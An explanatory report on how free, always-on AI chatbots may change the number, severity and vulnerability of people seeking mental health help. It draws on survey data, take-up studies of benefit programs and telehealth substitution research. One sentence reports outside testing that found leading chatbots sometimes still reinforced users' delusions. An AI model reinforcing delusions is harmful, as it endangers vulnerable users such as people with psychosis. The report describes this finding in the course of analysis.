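# How always-available AI helpers change who seeks help and the risks those people carry

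## What changes when help is always available

Help-seeking means turning to a person, service or tool for information, advice or support. People seek help from friends, doctors and helplines, and since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many also seek it from AI chatbots. A chatbot is usually free, needs no appointment and works at any hour. When help becomes that easy to get, more people may ask for it, and the newcomers may differ from the people who asked before. Most measurements of this change come from health care and emotional support, so conclusions about legal, financial or school advice rest largely on analogy with those fields.

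A person in the United States who is awake and in distress at 2 a.m. can look for a clinician, contact a crisis line or open a chatbot. Each option involves some friction, meaning anything that makes it harder to ask for help, such as cost, waiting, travel, forms, opening hours or embarrassment.

### Three options and their frictions

Someone who wants help when the clinician's office is closed has to call in the morning and then wait for an appointment. *Low availability, long wait times, and high geographic disparity*, a mystery-shopper study of outpatient psychiatry, sampled 948 psychiatrists in five US states in mid-2022. Only 18.5% could see new patients, and the median wait for an in-person appointment was 67 days. Phone and video appointments tend to be available sooner. *Availability of Mental Telehealth Services in the US* found a median wait of 14 days for a first telehealth appointment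 at mental health facilities, although state medians ranged from 4 days in North Carolina to 75 in Maine. People can also seek help from a family doctor. New patients in large US cities waited an average of 23.5 days for a physical in 2025, and the average was 4 days in Miami and 69 in Boston, according to survey results that the American Academy of Family Physicians published in *Appointment wait times in family medicine up 16% since 2009*.

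Waiting is only one reason people go without mental health treatment. In the 2025 national survey by SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for mental health and substance use services, 72.9% of people who felt they needed mental health treatment but did not get it thought they should have been able to handle the problem on their own. In the same group, 61.4% thought treatment would cost too much, 48.3% did not have enough time, and 44.9% did not know how or where to get it.

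A crisis line removes the need to book and most of the wait. The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which replaced an older national number in July 2022, is free, confidential and open around the clock. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the line's performance up to September 2025. Counselors answered calls in a monthly average of 31 to 39 seconds, while the monthly average for texts ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes. People who use the website's chat must first fill in a short survey, and officials told GAO that shortening it was one reason contacts grew.

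The remaining friction is mostly worry about what happens after the call. Counselors may call emergency services if they think it necessary. In NAMI/Ipsos' *Summer 2026 988 & Policy Priorities* (2026), a poll for the National Alliance on Mental Illness, over half of Americans said cost and police involvement might deter them from calling. LGBTQ+ respondents worried about a police response more often than others did (69% against 49%). Among older adults, the National Poll on Healthy Aging (2026) found that privacy was the most common concern about crisis lines, at 26%, followed by embarrassment or shame at 16% and the prospect of a hospital visit at 15%. Twelve percent worried about cost. The line itself is free, so part of this friction rests on a mistaken belief, but that belief can still keep people from calling.

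A chatbot answers immediately, and no person is on the other end to judge the user or send an ambulance. In a survey by the health policy organization KFF (2026), 65% of Americans who had used AI for health information said a major reason was wanting quick information or support. Smaller shares cited being more comfortable looking things up in private (36%), being unable to afford a provider (19%), and having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment (18%). These answers cover physical as well as mental health, so they are only a rough guide to why someone seeks mental health help from a chatbot at 2 a.m. Still, they suggest that speed is a bigger part of the attraction than price.

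Some barriers remain even when help is always available. Users need a device and a connection, have to put their trouble into words, and may not want a company to hold the record. In the same poll, 77% of adults said they were concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools. Pew Research Center surveys reported by The Next Web (2026) found that 51% of US adults don't use chatbots at all, and 60% of those non-users attributed this to a lack of interest. Cheaper or faster access would probably persuade few of the people who aren't interested.

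### How many people, how severe, how vulnerable

Making help easier to get raises three separate questions: how many people seek it, how severe their problems are, and how vulnerable they are. Any one of these can change a lot while another hardly changes.

Severity is how serious a person's problem is when they seek help, as indicated by a symptom questionnaire score or the presence of suicidal thoughts, for example. Vulnerability refers to traits or circumstances that make harm from bad help more likely, such as youth, isolation or a psychotic illness, in which a person may lose touch with reality. The two often occur together, but not always. A 14-year-old with mild worries about an exam has a low-severity problem but may still take poor advice at face value. An adult with much worse symptoms may have a therapist and a spouse who would notice strange suggestions from a chatbot.

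A service's user mix is the share of its users at each level of severity and vulnerability. To describe it, researchers have to measure severity in thousands of people, which in practice means using a short questionnaire.

### The PHQ-4

On the PHQ-4 (Patient Health Questionnaire-4), respondents rate how often over the last two weeks they have had two symptoms of anxiety (nervousness and worry they could not control) and two of depression (loss of interest or pleasure, and low or hopeless mood). Each answer scores from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", so the total runs from 0 to 12. The University of California's scoring sheet sorts the totals into none (0–2), mild (3–5), moderate (6–8) and severe (9–12). A common cutoff is 6, which *Cross-Sectional Analysis of Mental Health among University Students* treats as a "yellow flag" for a depressive or anxiety disorder. Someone who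 felt nervous nearly every day (3), could not stop worrying on more than half the days (2) and felt low on several days (1) would reach it.

A score of 6 or more is a reason to look further, but McGill University's *Anxiety & Depression (PHQ-4)* points out that it is not a diagnosis. In the university-student study, the two depression questions alone, with a cutoff of 3 out of 6, correctly flagged 83% of people with major depression (the sensitivity) but also wrongly flagged 8% of people without it (a specificity of 92%).

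If 1,000 people answer these questions and 100 of them are depressed, the questions flag 83 of the 100 and also 72 of the other 900, so barely more than half of the flagged people are depressed. If 400 of the 1,000 are depressed, the same questions flag 332 people correctly and 48 wrongly, so nearly nine in ten flags are right. The meaning of a high score depends partly on who answers, which makes scores harder to interpret when the mix of users is changing.

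The PHQ-4 also has no question about suicide. A person with suicidal thoughts can score below 6, so researchers who want to count such people have to ask about suicidal thoughts separately.

### Average severity and the number of severe cases

Suppose a counseling service that sees people only by appointment opens a free chat that runs all night. The numbers below are invented, and for simplicity every user scores either 4 or 9 on the PHQ-4.

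| | Appointments only | With all-night chat |
|---|---|---|
| Users scoring 9 | 40 | 100 |
| Users scoring 4 | 60 | 900 |
| All users | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average score | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Share scoring 6 or more | 40% | 10% |

The average user is now less ill, and the share of users above the cutoff has fallen to a quarter of what it was. Yet the number of severely distressed users has risen from 40 to 100, because the total number of users grew tenfold. The number of severe cases rises whenever the total grows by a larger factor than the severe share shrinks.

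So the manager who reports that the new users have milder problems on average and the night counselor who reports more emergencies than ever are both right. For safety, the number of severely distressed people usually matters more than the average severity. If one in a hundred conversations with such people goes badly wrong, 250 of these conversations do more damage than 100, however many easy conversations take place alongside them.

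Users' vulnerability can rise even as average severity falls. If 10 of the original 100 users had nobody close to talk to, and 250 of the later 1,000 have nobody, the isolated share has risen from 10% to 25%.

None of this shows that real services follow the pattern. But many people with severe problems get no treatment, and easier access could in principle reach them. SAMHSA's *Mental Health Treatment among Adults Who Had Serious Thoughts of Suicide* (2026) estimates that 14.3 million US adults had such thoughts in 2024 and that only 50.3% of them received any mental health treatment that year, leaving about 7 million who did not. We would need evidence to know whether such people would seek help if it were easier to get. If they did, the extra severe cases would not necessarily be bad news, since some of them would otherwise have had no help at all.

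### The adjusted odds ratio

Studies of who uses a service often report odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. In the same SAMHSA brief, 53.8% of insured adults with serious thoughts of suicide received treatment, compared with 26.1% of uninsured adults with such thoughts. The odds of receiving treatment were 0.538 / 0.462, or about 1.16, for the insured and 0.261 / 0.739, or about 0.35, for the uninsured, which gives an odds ratio of roughly 3.3.

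The insured were only about twice as likely to get treatment, though (53.8% versus 26.1%). An odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities when an event is rare, but further from 1 than that ratio when the event is common. Readers who take "odds of 3.3" to mean "3.3 times as likely" will therefore overestimate the difference.

A raw comparison like this one may also mix insurance up with other things. College graduates with suicidal thoughts received treatment more often than people who had not finished high school (57.0% against 34.0%), and they may also be insured more often. An adjusted odds ratio is an attempt to compare people who are alike on the other characteristics in the data. Researchers usually get it from a logistic regression, a model of the form

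log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability of the outcome and each x is a characteristic such as age, sex or insurance. Raising the number e to the power b₁ gives the adjusted odds ratio for x₁. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value below 1 means lower odds. In SAMHSA (2025), for instance, men with a mental illness had an adjusted odds ratio of 0.5 for receiving treatment, compared with women.

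*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which the adjusted odds of seeking mental health advice from a chatbot were 1.89 times as high among young people who had recently spoken with a physician about their mental health as among those who had not. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.18 to 3.03. It excludes 1, which would mean no difference between the groups, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The result doesn't show whether the visit led to the chatbot use, the chatbot use led to the visit, or worse symptoms led to both, and the researchers could adjust only for what they measured.

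Statistical adjustment can even obscure who uses a chatbot, so the unadjusted percentages are often better for describing its users. If a third of the users are under 18, the chatbot has to be safe for them, whether they came because of their age or because of something associated with it.

### Chatbots as a source of support

Using AI for help with mental health is already common. KFF surveyed 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 16% had used AI tools in the past year for information or advice about their mental health. By comparison, SAMHSA estimates that 21.6% of adults received any mental health treatment in 2025. The two groups overlap, and the AI figure includes some light use. Of all adults, 11% had used AI to look up symptoms or general information about a condition, and 9% had used it to talk through personal concerns as they might with a companion.

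The best-known chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, are general-purpose products that draft emails, fix code and reply to someone who cannot sleep. Newsday describes such assistants as marketed mainly for productivity, and for the most part their makers did not build them as care or test them as a clinic would test a treatment. In an interview for *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026), Hao Yu, who studies young people's use of AI at Harvard Medical School, said their advantages include constant availability and patience, especially for people in areas with few clinicians. But Yu also said that the models are not designed to give mental health advice, and that there is little empirical evidence on whether companies have kept their promises about safeguards. According to Newsday, outside testing by the nonprofit Transluce found in 2026 that leading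 models had become less likely to encourage discussions of suicide but still sometimes reinforced delusions.

A pre-deployment evaluation is any test of an AI system's behavior or effects before release, whether it uses people, simulated users or written prompts. When it uses people, the trial population is everyone who enrolls after recruitment, screening and exclusions. The deployed population is everyone who uses the system after release. A developer might recruit 200 adult volunteers, turn away anyone with recent suicidal thoughts, watch the rest chat for a month and see no serious harm. That result is useful evidence about the participants, but much weaker evidence about an isolated 15-year-old who opens the same chatbot at 2 a.m. How many such users there will be depends on whom friction had been keeping from seeking help.

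## How barriers decide who asks for help

Economists who study public benefits have long asked whom friction keeps away, because many people who qualify for a benefit never claim it. Their basic model also fits a counseling service or a chatbot. A person seeks help when the benefit they expect, b, exceeds the cost of asking, c:

b > c

The cost covers every kind of friction, measured on the same scale as the benefit.

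Suppose the barrier c falls from 8 to 3. Someone who expects a benefit of 10 from asking asks in both cases, and someone who expects 2 asks in neither. Someone who expects 5 is a marginal user, meaning a person who seeks help only because the barrier fell. In this model, any change in the user mix comes from marginal users, so the change depends on whether they are milder or more severe cases than the people who were already asking.

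Because b is the benefit a person expects from help, it can be wrong. A person who thinks counseling never works, or who does not recognize their low mood as depression, has a small b even if help would do them a lot of good.

### When newcomers are milder and when they are sicker

If everyone faces the same barriers to asking for help, and sicker people gain more from it, only people above a certain severity will find asking worthwhile. When the barriers fall, this cutoff falls too, and every new user has milder symptoms than every existing user. In practice, people with the same symptoms expect different benefits, so the two groups would overlap, but the new users would usually still have milder symptoms on average.

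The result can reverse if the barriers also rise with severity. Depression can make a phone call exhausting, a fee is harder to afford when someone has lost their job to illness, and shame may be strongest in people with the most to disclose. If the barriers grow faster than the benefit of getting help as severity rises, severe cases are overrepresented among the people who stay away. Removing the extra barriers brings them in, and the new users are then sicker than the existing ones.

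An invented population of 1,000 people illustrates both cases. In it, 600 people have mild problems (a PHQ-4 score of 4), 300 have moderate problems (a score of 7) and 100 have severe problems (a score of 10). Expected benefits are spread evenly from 0 to 10 in the mild group, 0 to 20 in the moderate group and 0 to 50 in the severe group. In the first case, the barrier to asking is 5 for everyone, and half of the mild group, three quarters of the moderate group and nine tenths of the severe group expect a benefit larger than that. In the second case, the barrier is 5 for the mild group, 14 for the moderate group and 45 for the severe group. In the last column, a new service has lowered the barrier to 2 for everyone.

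| | People | Users if cost is 5 for all | Users if cost is 5, 14 or 45 | Users if cost is 2 for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (score 4) | 600 | 300 | 300 | 480 |
| Moderate (score 7) | 300 | 225 | 90 | 270 |
| Severe (score 10) | 100 | 90 | 10 | 96 |
| Total | 1,000 | 615 | 400 | 846 |
| Average score | 5.5 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 5.6 |

If the original barrier was 5 for everyone, the new service adds 231 users with an average severity score of 4.7. The average across all users falls from 6.0 to 5.6, and the number of high-severity users rises only slightly, from 90 to 96. If the original barrier rose with severity, the same service adds 446 users with an average score of 6.4. The average across all users rises, and the number of high-severity users increases from 10 to 96.

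The service has the same users either way, so a survey of current chatbot users can't show whom the chatbot brought in unless researchers also know who was asking for help before.

The number of users with severe problems rises in both cases. In this model, lowering the barriers for everyone can never reduce that number, because no existing user has a reason to leave. A service with limited staff might be an exception, since newcomers lengthen the queue, which raises the barrier for everyone else.

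### Hassle as a filter

If friction mostly deters people with mild needs, it could be useful. Nichols and Zeckhauser made this argument about welfare programs in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982). A government can't directly observe how much each applicant needs help, so it risks paying people who could do without. One remedy is to make applicants go through an "ordeal" to qualify, an otherwise useless burden such as tedious paperwork. Suppose one eligible person would gain 100 utiles (units of well-being) from a payment and another only 10. An ordeal that takes away 11 utiles would leave the first person 89 ahead and the second 1 behind, so only the first would apply. The ordeal wastes 11 utiles, but the program saves the second person's payment.

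The filter works even better when the ordeal is easier on needier people. Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes, would cover the care of one girl with viral encephalitis only if she stayed in the hospital. She preferred to be at home, and President Reagan had the requirement waived. Nichols and Zeckhauser did not object to the exception, but argued that such a rule might still make sense on average. Most very sick patients would want to be in a hospital anyway and so would lose nothing by the rule, while someone with a minor complaint would hesitate to be admitted.

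Their paper is theoretical, and its conclusion depends on who finds the ordeal hard. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, a study of US disability benefits, showed that the same kind of model can give the opposite answer. The appendix by Deshpande and Li compares people who are able to work with people who are not. Within each group, people differ in how much they would like to work, and these preferences are spread evenly over a range of width W. If an ordeal adds Δc to the cost of applying, the share of the group that it deters is

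Δc / W

An ordeal deters a larger share of whichever group it burdens more. People who could be earning good wages lose more pay by standing in line, so a line mostly deters people who can work, as Nichols and Zeckhauser expected. A long and confusing form is harder for people who struggle with paperwork. If those are mostly the people who cannot work, the form deters the applicants the program is for.

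People seeking mental health care have to wait, but they also have to search directories, call practices and work out what their insurance covers. Not knowing where to get treatment, a common problem in the SAMHSA survey, is more like struggling with a confusing form than waiting in line.

### What happened when Social Security offices closed

The US Social Security Administration runs two disability programs. Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) is for people with a work history, and Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is for people with low incomes and few assets. The agency's local offices help people apply, while state agencies make the medical decisions. After 2000 the agency closed 118 local offices, which made applying harder without changing the medical standard.

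Deshpande and Li compared zip codes that had just lost their nearest office with zip codes that would lose theirs more than two years later. Comparing areas with and without a closing could have been misleading, because offices serving fewer people were more likely to close. Among offices that eventually closed, no characteristic they measured consistently predicted when an office would close. Applications in the two groups of zip codes had also followed parallel trends before the closings.

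After a closing, applications fell by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%. Both were still down two years later. If the closings had deterred people at random, the two numbers would have fallen by the same percentage. If they had mostly deterred people with weak claims, awards would have fallen by less than applications. Awards fell by more, so the missing applicants had stronger claims than the average applicant. Deshpande and Li express this as a ratio of the approval rate after the closing to the rate before it:

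(1 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.93

The counts support the same conclusion. Each zip code lost about 3.3 applications and 2.6 awards per quarter, so roughly 79% of the missing applications would have succeeded, versus about 55% of applications in the comparison areas.

This calculation assumes that examiners would have treated the same person the same way before and after the office closed. If people submitted less evidence without an office to help them, some of the drop in awards might come from people who applied and were wrongly refused. In either case, people who met the standard went without benefits.

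Deshpande and Li sorted applicants into four severity groups according to how their claims ended. The effect was largest in the middle.

| Severity | Outcome of the claim | Change in applications |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No approval | −4.8% |
| Medium | Approval only on appeal | −34% |
| High | Approval at the first stage, with improvement expected or possible | −17% |
| Very high | Approval at the first stage, with no improvement expected | −3.3% |

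The changes for the low and very high groups are too small to distinguish from zero. Neither simple version of the model predicts this pattern, in which friction deters the middle and leaves both ends almost untouched. Deshpande and Li explain it with a slightly richer rule, under which a person applies if

p × (b − w) > c

where p is the chance of approval, b is now the disability payment, w is what the person could gain from working instead, and c is the cost of applying. The sickest people are nearly certain of approval and can earn little, so they keep applying. The healthiest applicants have a poor chance, but many have few job skills, so even a small chance of benefits is worth some trouble. People in the middle have less certain claims than the sickest and better alternatives than the least skilled, and extra hassle can tip them into giving up. The researchers built this explanation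 to fit the result, so it deserves less confidence than the result itself.

Applications also fell more among people with less education, by 14% among those who had not finished high school, 7% among high school graduates and 5% among college graduates. Applications for mental conditions fell by 12%, about twice the drop for musculoskeletal conditions such as back pain. This fits the idea that some illnesses make applying harder, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

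The added delays look small. The drive to the nearest open office took about 10 minutes longer, the wait there grew by just under 5 minutes, and offices took 3.4 more days to process an application. Deshpande and Li estimate that the extra driving distance accounted for only 4% of the lost applications, crowding at the remaining offices for 54%, and other burdens of switching offices for the rest. The crowding also affected people in neighboring zip codes whose own office had stayed open, and applications there fell by 4.6% and awards by 9.3%. A chatbot avoids most of this problem, because a developer can add computing capacity far more easily than a benefits agency can add trained staff.

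Whether the closings made targeting worse depends partly on whom the program should serve. Under the government's standard, Deshpande and Li estimated that the closings cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved. If only the most severe cases deserve benefits, the savings exceed the costs, because the closings hardly affected those people.

Office closings elsewhere have had different effects. After British Columbia roughly halved the number of its social assistance offices, Hicks (2025), in *The Effects of Field Office Closures on Social Assistance Take-Up and Targeting*, found that a closure cut local welfare caseloads by 11.5%. Disability caseloads fell by a statistically insignificant 1.6%. The welfare losses were somewhat larger among younger people, healthier people and those who had never received benefits, but Hicks found little overall change in targeting. Bitler, Cook and colleagues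 (2025), in *The Intersection of Place and Need*, found that local food-stamp participation in one US state fell by 7–9% in the two years after an office closed. Dahan and Tarshish, in *The unexpected impact of geographic access on take-up of social benefits*, found no significant effect from opening or closing offices in Israel. Harder access usually means fewer claimants, but which people drop out seems to vary by program.

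### What happened when food stamps became easier to get

In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) report a randomized trial that lowered the barriers to getting food stamps, officially the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). The trial included about 30,000 people in Pennsylvania aged 60 or over who were on Medicaid but not receiving SNAP, most of whom probably qualified for it. A third received nothing. Another third received a letter saying that they probably qualified, with a number to call, and most of those who didn't call also got a reminder postcard. The last third received a nearly identical letter with the number of a nonprofit organization, whose staff filled in the application over the phone and helped callers gather their documents.

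Nine months later, 6% of the group that received nothing had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got only information and 18% of those who were also offered help. The people the letters brought in were less needy than those who enrolled unprompted. SNAP pays more to people with lower incomes, so payment size is a rough measure of need. Enrollees' average monthly payment was $146 in the group that received nothing, $115 in the information group and $101 in the group offered help. Enrollees in the two groups that got letters also had fewer chronic conditions (about 5.4 on average, against 6.5).

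These averages understate how different the marginal users were, because each group also contains people who would have enrolled anyway. In the group offered help, those people make up about 6 of the 18 percentage points. If they received $146 on average, as in the group left alone, the people in the other 12 points must have received about $79 on average for the overall average to be $101.

Even so, the program reached more of the poorest people. The share of enrollees receiving $194 a month, the most a one-person household could get, was 20.6% in the group left alone and 14.7% in the group offered help. But three times as many people enrolled in the group offered help, so about 270 people in that group received $194, compared with about 120 in the other.

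The two American studies seem to conflict. Harder access to disability benefits drove away people with strong claims, while easier access to food stamps drew in people with weaker needs. Part of the explanation may be how hard it was to apply before each change. In an earlier version of their paper, Deshpande and Li (2017) contrasted the office closings, which made a difficult application harder, with an experiment in Indonesia that added a small hurdle where there had been none. Indonesian households that would have been enrolled automatically in a welfare program had to apply in person, which mostly screened out richer households. The people who would give up on a long medical application may differ from those who would skip a short trip to an office.

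The food-stamp trial also removed only some of the barriers. People still had to open a letter and make a phone call, and about 70% of those sent a letter never called. These people looked needier than the callers on the researchers' measures of income and health. An effort that reached them might have had the opposite effect on the average. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo also found signs that needier people underestimated the value of applying by more than others did. In the model, their b was too low, and making it easier to apply doesn't correct that.

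The two studies' results are also similar in one way. In both places, many of the neediest people applied despite the obstacles, and the people whose decision depended on the obstacles had less serious needs. The office closings barely affected applications from people with the most severe disabilities, and the Pennsylvanians who enrolled without a letter were needier than those who enrolled only after getting one. This shouldn't be treated as a general rule, given the 70% who never called. Both studies also concern government payments, which differ from emotional support. Telehealth and Oregon's 2008 lottery for Medicaid coverage are closer comparisons because both made health care easier to get.

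### Which frictions a chatbot removes

A chatbot cuts the wait, the price and some of the embarrassment of asking for help. It may also lower the kind of barrier that matters most in Deshpande and Li's appendix, because users can describe a problem in their own words and ask for a simpler explanation as often as they like. In the food-stamp trial, about 60% of callers applied when someone helped them with the form, compared with about 31% of callers who had only information. If a chatbot can do part of that work, it could reach people who can't manage the paperwork alone. But this comparison is generous to the chatbot, because the nonprofit's staff spent an average of 47 minutes on the phone with each caller who ended up applying and also dealt with follow-up questions from the state.

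Disability programs and clinics can also screen people after they apply, which chatbots mostly don't do. An examiner checks every completed disability claim, and a clinic can assess new patients and refer some of them elsewhere. A general-purpose chatbot replies to anyone who opens it, perhaps after an age check. If the old barriers were keeping away people for whom the help is unsuitable, chatbots have little else to screen them out.

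Other barriers remain, and they may most affect the people with the greatest needs. Besides a device and a connection, users need to read and write well enough to follow the conversation, although voice features help with this. People could apply for SSDI online while Social Security offices were closing. After a closing, online applications rose by 14%, but from such a low base that this added only about 0.4 applications per zip code per quarter, against a total loss of 3.3. High school graduates accounted for most of the increase. A chatbot is easier to use than a government web form, but people who avoid such forms may well avoid chatbots too. In the invented example, if the new service had lowered the severe group's barrier from 45 to only 40, it would have had 20 severe users instead of 96.

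The hardest barrier to remove is not knowing that one needs help. Most people with an unmet need in the SAMHSA survey thought they should manage on their own, and making a service free does not change that belief. But a general-purpose chatbot can reach such people because they may already be using it for something else. Someone who would never call a clinic might mention three sleepless weeks while asking for help with a cover letter. A person in the early stages of psychosis might not feel ill, and might open the chatbot to work on a theory about secret messages in the news. The model describes people who decide to seek help, so it leaves out these users, some of whom are among the most vulnerable chatbot users.

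## How much demand is new: evidence from telehealth

Years before ChatGPT appeared, telehealth (medical care by phone, video or text) had removed the trip to the clinic and much of the wait. The kind closest to a chatbot is direct-to-consumer telehealth, in which a patient opens an app or calls a company at any hour and talks to whichever clinician is free. Some of these contacts replace a visit the patient would have made anyway (substitution), and the rest would not have happened without the service (new demand). Insurers want to know the split because a cheap online visit saves them money only if it replaces a more expensive one. The split also shows how much more people seek help when it is easier to get.

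### Estimating visits that never happened

Most studies use insurance claims, the bills that clinicians send to insurers, which record who saw whom, when and for what diagnosis. Suppose a group of patients makes V telehealth visits in a year, and its total number of visits of all kinds is D higher than it would have been without telehealth. The share of telehealth visits that replaced other visits is then

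1 − D / V

If 100 telehealth visits raise the total by 60, they must have replaced 40 others, and the share is 40%.

Insurance claims show how many telehealth visits people made, but not how many of those visits were new demand, because nobody knows how many visits the same people would have made without telehealth. Researchers have to estimate that number, and much of the disagreement between studies comes from how they do so.

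One way to estimate how much telehealth demand is new is to ask patients whether they would otherwise have sought care. In *Using Virtual Emergency Medicine Clinicians as a Health System Entry Point*, a survey of people who had used a virtual urgent care service, 34 of 176 (19%) said they would not have. Telehealth companies have used similar surveys to argue that only about 10% of their visits are new, according to *Health Affairs* (2017), a Healthcare Innovation news article. These surveys probably understate new demand, because people who sought help tend to say they would have sought it somewhere else, even though they never had to make that choice.

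*Outpatient Care Among Users and Nonusers of Direct-to-Patient Telehealth* (Cuellar et al., 2022) compared telehealth users with nonusers among 660,546 privately insured Americans who had at least one visit for a respiratory, urinary or eye problem in 2017. After adjustment for age, illness and other differences, telehealth users averaged 0.13 primary care visits for these problems during the year, and nonusers averaged 0.57. This gap doesn't establish that telehealth replaced in-person care. It would appear even if every telehealth visit were new, because nonusers had to see someone in person to be included in the sample and telehealth users did not.

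### Respiratory illness in California

Ashwood, Mehrotra and colleagues (2017), in *Direct-To-Consumer Telehealth May Increase Access To Care But Does Not Decrease Spending*, analyzed claims from over 300,000 patients between 2011 and 2013. The patients were covered by California's public employee system, which began offering the telehealth company Teladoc to some members in 2012. The researchers estimated that 12% of telehealth visits for acute respiratory illnesses replaced visits to other providers and 88% were new. A telehealth visit cost about half as much as an office visit, but the new visits cost more than the replaced visits saved, so annual spending on these illnesses rose by $45 per telehealth user.

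The researchers used a matched difference-in-differences analysis. They paired telehealth users with nonusers who looked similar beforehand, then subtracted the change in nonusers' visits from the change in users' visits. The result is right only if both groups' visits would have changed by the same amount without telehealth.

Ellegård, Kjellsson and Mattisson (2021) argue in *An App Call a Day Keeps the Patient Away?* that telehealth users and nonusers matched on past records are unlikely to need the same amount of care, because people turn to telehealth when they have suddenly fallen ill. In an invented example, 100 users make 100 telehealth visits and 60 office visits, while 100 matched nonusers make 72 office visits. Comparing the two groups suggests that telehealth replaced 12 office visits. But if the users had more colds that year and would have made 105 office visits without telehealth,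 it replaced 45.

### A fee that starts at 20

Ellegård and colleagues avoided this problem by studying a price change unrelated to patients' health. In 2018, young people in Sweden's two largest regions could consult the main online doctor services for free until their 20th birthday, after which they paid about €25. At the largest company, around 80% of patients got an appointment within 30 minutes, so the fee was the main remaining barrier.

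In one of the regions, patients also had to start paying for ordinary clinic visits at 20. The researchers therefore compared people who turned 20 in 2018 with people who had turned 20 before the apps took off in mid-2016. In the earlier group, clinic visits dropped at the birthday. In 2018 the drop had all but vanished, apparently because some people who gave up the apps went to a clinic instead. The difference between the groups was 0.067 clinic visits per person per year. Online consultations fell by 0.15 per person per year, or about half, so the share that replaced clinic visits was

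0.067 / 0.15 ≈ 0.45

The other 55% of the lost consultations had no clinic visit to take their place.

This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 84%. But the researchers found no similar jumps at the 19th or 21st birthday, and a simpler analysis of Stockholm alone, where the clinic fee didn't change at 20, gave 48%. The version published in *The Economic Journal* in January 2026 puts the share at 45% to 46%, according to Patient Care Online's *Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine Replaces About Half of In-Person Visits Among Young Adults* (2026). The estimate covers only consultations that people gave up when they had to pay. People who kept paying may have had more pressing problems, and more of their consultations may have replaced clinic visits.

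The two studies' results differ most for respiratory infections, the illness they both cover. Telehealth visits for them were mostly new demand in California, but in Sweden online consultations replaced clinic visits at least one for one. The countries, ages and years differ, but the method probably explains part of the gap. When Ellegård and Kjellsson earlier applied difference-in-differences to another Swedish region, they found no sign of substitution either. The Californian estimate of 88% new demand is therefore probably too high.

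### Services that mostly replaced visits

Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, gave its employees a free telehealth service in July 2017. The health system's own nurse practitioners staffed it around the clock, could see patients' records and arranged follow-up care. Chaiyachati, Snider and Mitra (2023), in *Economics of a Health System's Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine for Its Employees*, concluded that the service increased use only marginally. Visits for the ten conditions it treated most often rose by 9.7% compared with the earlier trend.

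Penn's 9.7% can't be compared directly with the Californian 88% because the two percentages have different denominators. Penn's figure is a share of all visits for those conditions, and by early 2018 the service handled nearly 20% of them. If employees would have made 100 visits without the service, they made about 110 with it, including about 22 on the service. Roughly 10 of those 22 were new, or 44%, which is closer to the Swedish 55% than to the Californian 88%. This calculation is rough, and the study had no comparison group, so the 9.7% could include the effects of other changes around the same time.

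The American Telemedicine Association's *Multi-System Analysis* (2025) reports much more replacement, estimating that 74% of virtual visits replaced other care. It covers 1.67 million patients at nine health systems, all on Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. Between 2019 and 2023, telehealth visits at these systems grew almost 32-fold, while total visits rose by only 0.25 per Medicare patient.

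The association has an interest in a high estimate. Its chief executive has urged Congress to extend Medicare's telehealth coverage (Medical Economics, 2026), and that coverage looks cheaper if virtual visits replace other visits. The analysis is aimed at federal budget analysts and contrasts its 74% with the 30–50% that, according to the analysis, they usually assume. The health systems that supplied the data also provide telehealth. These interests don't make the estimate wrong, but it is imprecise. Results ranged from 30% at one system to 320% at another (a figure above 100% means total visits fell). The confidence interval for the change in visits ran from a fall of 0.57 to a rise of 1.19 per patient, so the data are compatible with a sizable increase.

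The analysis also lacks a comparison group. Lee, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *The volume of outpatient office visits did not increase for specialties*, used other Medicare data, covering 60.5 million patients, to compare specialties that adopted telehealth to different degrees. Visits fell by 14% after the pandemic began even in specialties that barely used telehealth, such as eye care and orthopedic surgery. In a simple before-and-after comparison, a fall like that would look like replacement by telehealth.

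Lee and colleagues nevertheless reached a similar conclusion with a better design. Visits fell by 18% in behavioral health, where telehealth made up 43.8% of visits after the pandemic, so heavy telehealth use did not coincide with growth in total visits. By contrast, Saharkhiz, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Telehealth Expansion and Medicare Beneficiaries' Care Quality and Access*, compared areas and found 0.30 more clinician encounters per patient every six months where telehealth use was high than where it was low.

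### Strangers on demand and doctors by appointment

| Study | Service | Share of telehealth visits that replaced others |
|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues | Outside company, on demand | 12% |
| Ellegård and colleagues | Outside companies, on demand | 45% |
| Chaiyachati and colleagues | Employer's own clinicians, on demand | About 56% (rough calculation above) |
| American Telemedicine Association | Patients' existing health systems, largely scheduled | 74% |

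New demand seems to be greatest when patients can reach a clinician they don't know on demand, and smallest when they have a scheduled video visit with a clinician they already see. The table exaggerates this pattern, because the method behind the lowest number tends to overstate new demand and the method behind the highest can overstate replacement. There are still good reasons to expect some difference.

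According to Lee and colleagues, a likely reason total visits didn't grow is that doctors with full schedules can't fit in more patients by seeing some of them on video. If so, the flat total reflects a limited supply of appointments and is weak evidence of how many more people wanted one. On-demand companies, by contrast, can draw on doctors anywhere in the country and may accept patients whom a clinic would turn away. In Sweden, a nurse at the clinic decides whether a caller needs a doctor and may recommend self-care instead, while the main apps took patients straight to a doctor and were paid for each consultation.

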